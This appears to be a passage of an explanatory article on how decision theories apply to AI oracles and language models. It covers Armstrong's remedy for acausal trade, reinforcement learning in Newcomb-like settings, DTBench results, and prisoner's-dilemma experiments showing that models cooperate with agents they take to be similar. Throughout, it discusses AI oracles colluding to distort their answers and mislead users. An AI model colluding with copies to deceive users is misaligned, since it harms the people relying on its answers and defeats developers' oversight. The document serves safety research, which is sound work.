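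Two CDT oracles would not make this trade. But a developer may control only one oracle, and Armstrong argued that an FDT oracle, B, could get a CDT oracle, A, to cooperate by committing to match A's choice. This works if B can observe A's answer before giving its own, because A's distortion then causes B's, and A gains 2 − 0 = 2. If B only predicts A's answer, an ordinary CDT oracle would treat the prediction as fixed, as in Newcomb's problem, and answer honestly.

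Armstrong's remedy combines the two theories. The oracle first assumes that its algorithm gives a fixed default answer wherever else it runs, including inside another oracle's model of it. It then chooses its own answer as if its choice had no effect on those other answers. If the default is honesty and B would respond to honesty with honesty, A expects to score 0 by being honest and −1 by distorting, so it answers honestly.

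This oracle ignores every such offer, so it doesn't have to distinguish a fair trade from extortion. But it may misjudge the other oracle, which could respond to A's real answer instead of the default. Armstrong did not recommend the theory for agents with broader aims. Using it, such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, refuse to cooperate with its own copy, and try to build a successor that used a different theory. The remedy also requires the oracle to be sure which oracle it is. If it is unsure, even a causal reasoner can be led to cooperate, as with the simulated participant in Newcomb's problem.

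### Training data that fits every theory

Developers usually train an AI system on examples rather than writing a decision theory into it, so the theory it follows, if it follows one consistently, depends on what the training rewards and how the system generalises.

Suppose developers train an oracle on historical records. Each example contains a question, the information available at the time, and the outcome. The outcome occurred before the oracle existed, so no answer could have influenced it. Given the information in the example, the probability of outcome y is the same whichever answer x the oracle gives:

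P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)) = P(y).

EDT and CDT therefore assign the same value as each other to any given answer. FDT assigns that value too, because changing the output of the oracle's procedure would not change the historical outcome. If it rained on 30% of days like the one in question, the best forecast under all three is 30%.

Oracles that followed different decision theories would then have the same loss on every example, so training could not select for one theory over another, even with more examples of the same kind. The difference would appear only after deployment, when an answer could affect the outcome or be evidence about what another oracle was doing.

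Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, because the outcomes in the data are the same whatever the oracle predicts. But they recognise that a capable acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on this data and act differently only where it could benefit from doing so.

One oracle might aim to give the most accurate forecast it can at the time, while another might want its forecast to turn out right. If the second oracle later had a chance to influence the event, it would try to make its earlier forecast come true. Historical examples offer no such chance, so both oracles would get the same training score.

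Training might select one kind of oracle over another because it is simpler. Hudson and Treutlein argue that an oracle that honestly reports its probabilities is simpler than one that maximises its expected score, because the second must estimate the same probabilities and then work out what to report. A similar argument might favour an oracle that never considers its copies. That argument is weaker for a language model, which may have already learnt to reason about copies from its training text and so would not need to develop the ability for forecasting.

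### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

Training can distinguish between policies if the environment responds to the learner. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this case mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Bell and colleagues let the rewards depend on both the agent's action and its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

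One example is a self-driving car. If a single car drives carefully on a randomly chosen day, other drivers do not know and treat it normally. But if a company's cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front. The policy changes how other drivers behave, even though no single careful manoeuvre does.

The learners they studied are value-based. Such a learner estimates the reward for each action from experience and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small prize is 5 and the large prize is 10. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box. The average rewards are

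one box: 10p

two boxes: 10p + 5.

The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking one box is therefore the best policy and earns 10. But at every value of p, the agent finds that taking two boxes earns 5 more than taking one. It takes two boxes more and more often, p falls to zero, and the agent ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues consider a learner that eventually chooses only the actions it estimates to be best, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. They prove that its policy can settle only on a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the learner still takes is among the best available given that policy. If some action were better, the learner would eventually discover this and change its behaviour. The proof does not assume that the learner has a causal model or any view about decision theory.

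The result depends on continued exploration. A learner that stopped taking both boxes early on might never find out that doing so gives a higher reward, and could keep taking one. The result also depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, one-boxing is followed by higher rewards, and Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. A learner that tried both actions would then learn to take one box, as an EDT agent would.

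The same distinction matters for the two oracles. Suppose they share a policy of distorting with probability p, but each randomizes independently. Honest answers then earn 3p points on average, and distorted ones earn 3p − 1. The policy earns 2p on average, so always distorting would earn the most. But a value-based learner would become honest, because honest answers earn 1 point more than distorted ones at every p. If the oracles instead shared their random numbers and always made the same choice, distorted answers would earn 2 points and honest ones 0, so the learner would learn to distort. Seemingly minor details of training can therefore determine whether similar oracles learn to cooperate against their users.

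Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always picks the action that currently looks best cannot settle on that policy, so it keeps changing cities.

A softmax learner, which gives higher probabilities to actions it estimates to be better and becomes more decisive over time, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and avoiding Death is worth 10. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability a, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a on average and Damascus 10a. These are equal when a is ⅔, which is also the best policy. In simulations, the learner reliably reached this policy if it became decisive slowly enough.

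But Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, in which such a learner almost surely never settles. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to take each a third of the time. Near that policy, whichever action the learner takes slightly more often earns more reward, so any imbalance grows. Further away, an action earns the most reward when the learner mostly takes a particular other action, so the learner's preferences keep cycling.

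These theorems cover only behaviour in the training environment, so they do not establish that a system trained there would reason like a causal decision theorist elsewhere. Bell and colleagues leave other training methods for later work, including policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in training language models. They mention earlier research on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Those learners usually arrive at the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in the oracle example is to distort.

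### What language models know and say

DTBench, the most extensive test of language models' views on these problems, began as a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about agents whose decisions give evidence about the decisions of similar agents.

Of the 537 questions, 407 test capability by asking, for example, what EDT recommends in a given case. Decision theorists would agree on the answers to these, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes by asking, for example, whether the model itself recommends one-boxing. These have no agreed answers, so they do not count towards the capability score.

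The capability questions have become easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, at maximum reasoning effort, answered 98% of them correctly in August 2026. A model with this score understands when its choice is evidence about a copy's choice, so we can't count on an advanced oracle failing to notice an opportunity to coordinate. The score does not measure whether the oracle would take that opportunity.

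The attitude questions are closer to that issue. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour EDT, and Anthropic saw the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

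Emery Cooper, who checked the DTBench questions, found 17 without a confounding factor on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. On 13 of these, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so a preference for FDT would not explain the disagreement. In one, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. Cooper notes that FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking there.

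Another 16 of its departures from EDT were on confounded questions. In one, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but it is also consistent with preferring EDT and considering the matter too minor to require a warning. Including these questions makes Opus 4.7 look less favourable to EDT than it is.

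Even a clear attitude score measures only what a model says it would choose or recommend. A model could endorse EDT because it has read good arguments for it, yet follow a different rule when it can gain points.

### How language models act

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each model made every decision 10 times. In other trials, the prompt either did not mention similarity or said that the score was unavailable.

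When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores affected them very differently:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from never to always over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
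| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%. The percentages are rough because there were only 10 decisions at each level, but the contrast between these models and GPT 5.4 mini is too large to be chance.

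Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the players' written reasoning. The players nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the similarity score rose, they increasingly argued that players who think alike will choose alike, and this argument appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning at some similarity levels. The cooperating models therefore seem to have acted on something like EDT rather than out of concern for the other player. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and so defected, as CDT recommends.

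EDT's recommendation depends on both the similarity score and what the agent expects the other player to do if the two do not choose alike. Kundu and colleagues found that most models assumed the other player would then defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. In the oracle example, let X be the probability that the two oracles choose alike. If B is otherwise honest, distorting is worth 2X − (1 − X) = 3X − 1 to A and honesty is worth 0, so A distorts when X is above one third. If B otherwise does the opposite of A, honesty is instead worth 3(1 − X), and A distorts only when X is above two thirds. Two oracles that follow EDT and receive the same score of 50% could therefore behave differently.

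Kundu and colleagues propose a model of this behaviour that lies between ordinary game theory and EDT for exact copies. Each player assumes that, if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if, under this assumption, neither player would gain by changing. For the two oracles, distortion by both is an equilibrium when b is at least one third. In the prisoner's dilemma that the models played, cooperation is the only equilibrium once b exceeds one half, so most of the cooperating models were somewhat more cautious than the theory predicts.

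The models' choices were much less sensitive to where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told them in some trials that it measured agreement on a benchmark, such as a set of moral dilemmas, and in others that it came from coin tosses or die rolls. A random score is no evidence about how another player reasons, so an EDT agent should ignore it. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random score as noise, and when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to benchmark scores. Some of the apparent EDT reasoning may therefore be a response to the word "similarity".

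Models also overestimated how similar they were. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The models agreed so rarely that these scores led them to defect almost every time. But when the models read one another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores. Pairs using their own judgements got about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating, compared with only about 2% for pairs using the measured scores.

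Cooperation between similar agents leaves both players better off in a prisoner's dilemma, but Kundu and colleagues warn that such agents might also collude against their users or other people. The two oracles are an example, since they gain by misleading the people who consult them. A developer could not rely on using different models to prevent this, because models from different companies may consider themselves similar enough to cooperate. A model's stated support for CDT would not be sufficient evidence of safety either, without tests of how it behaves when it would gain by distorting an answer.
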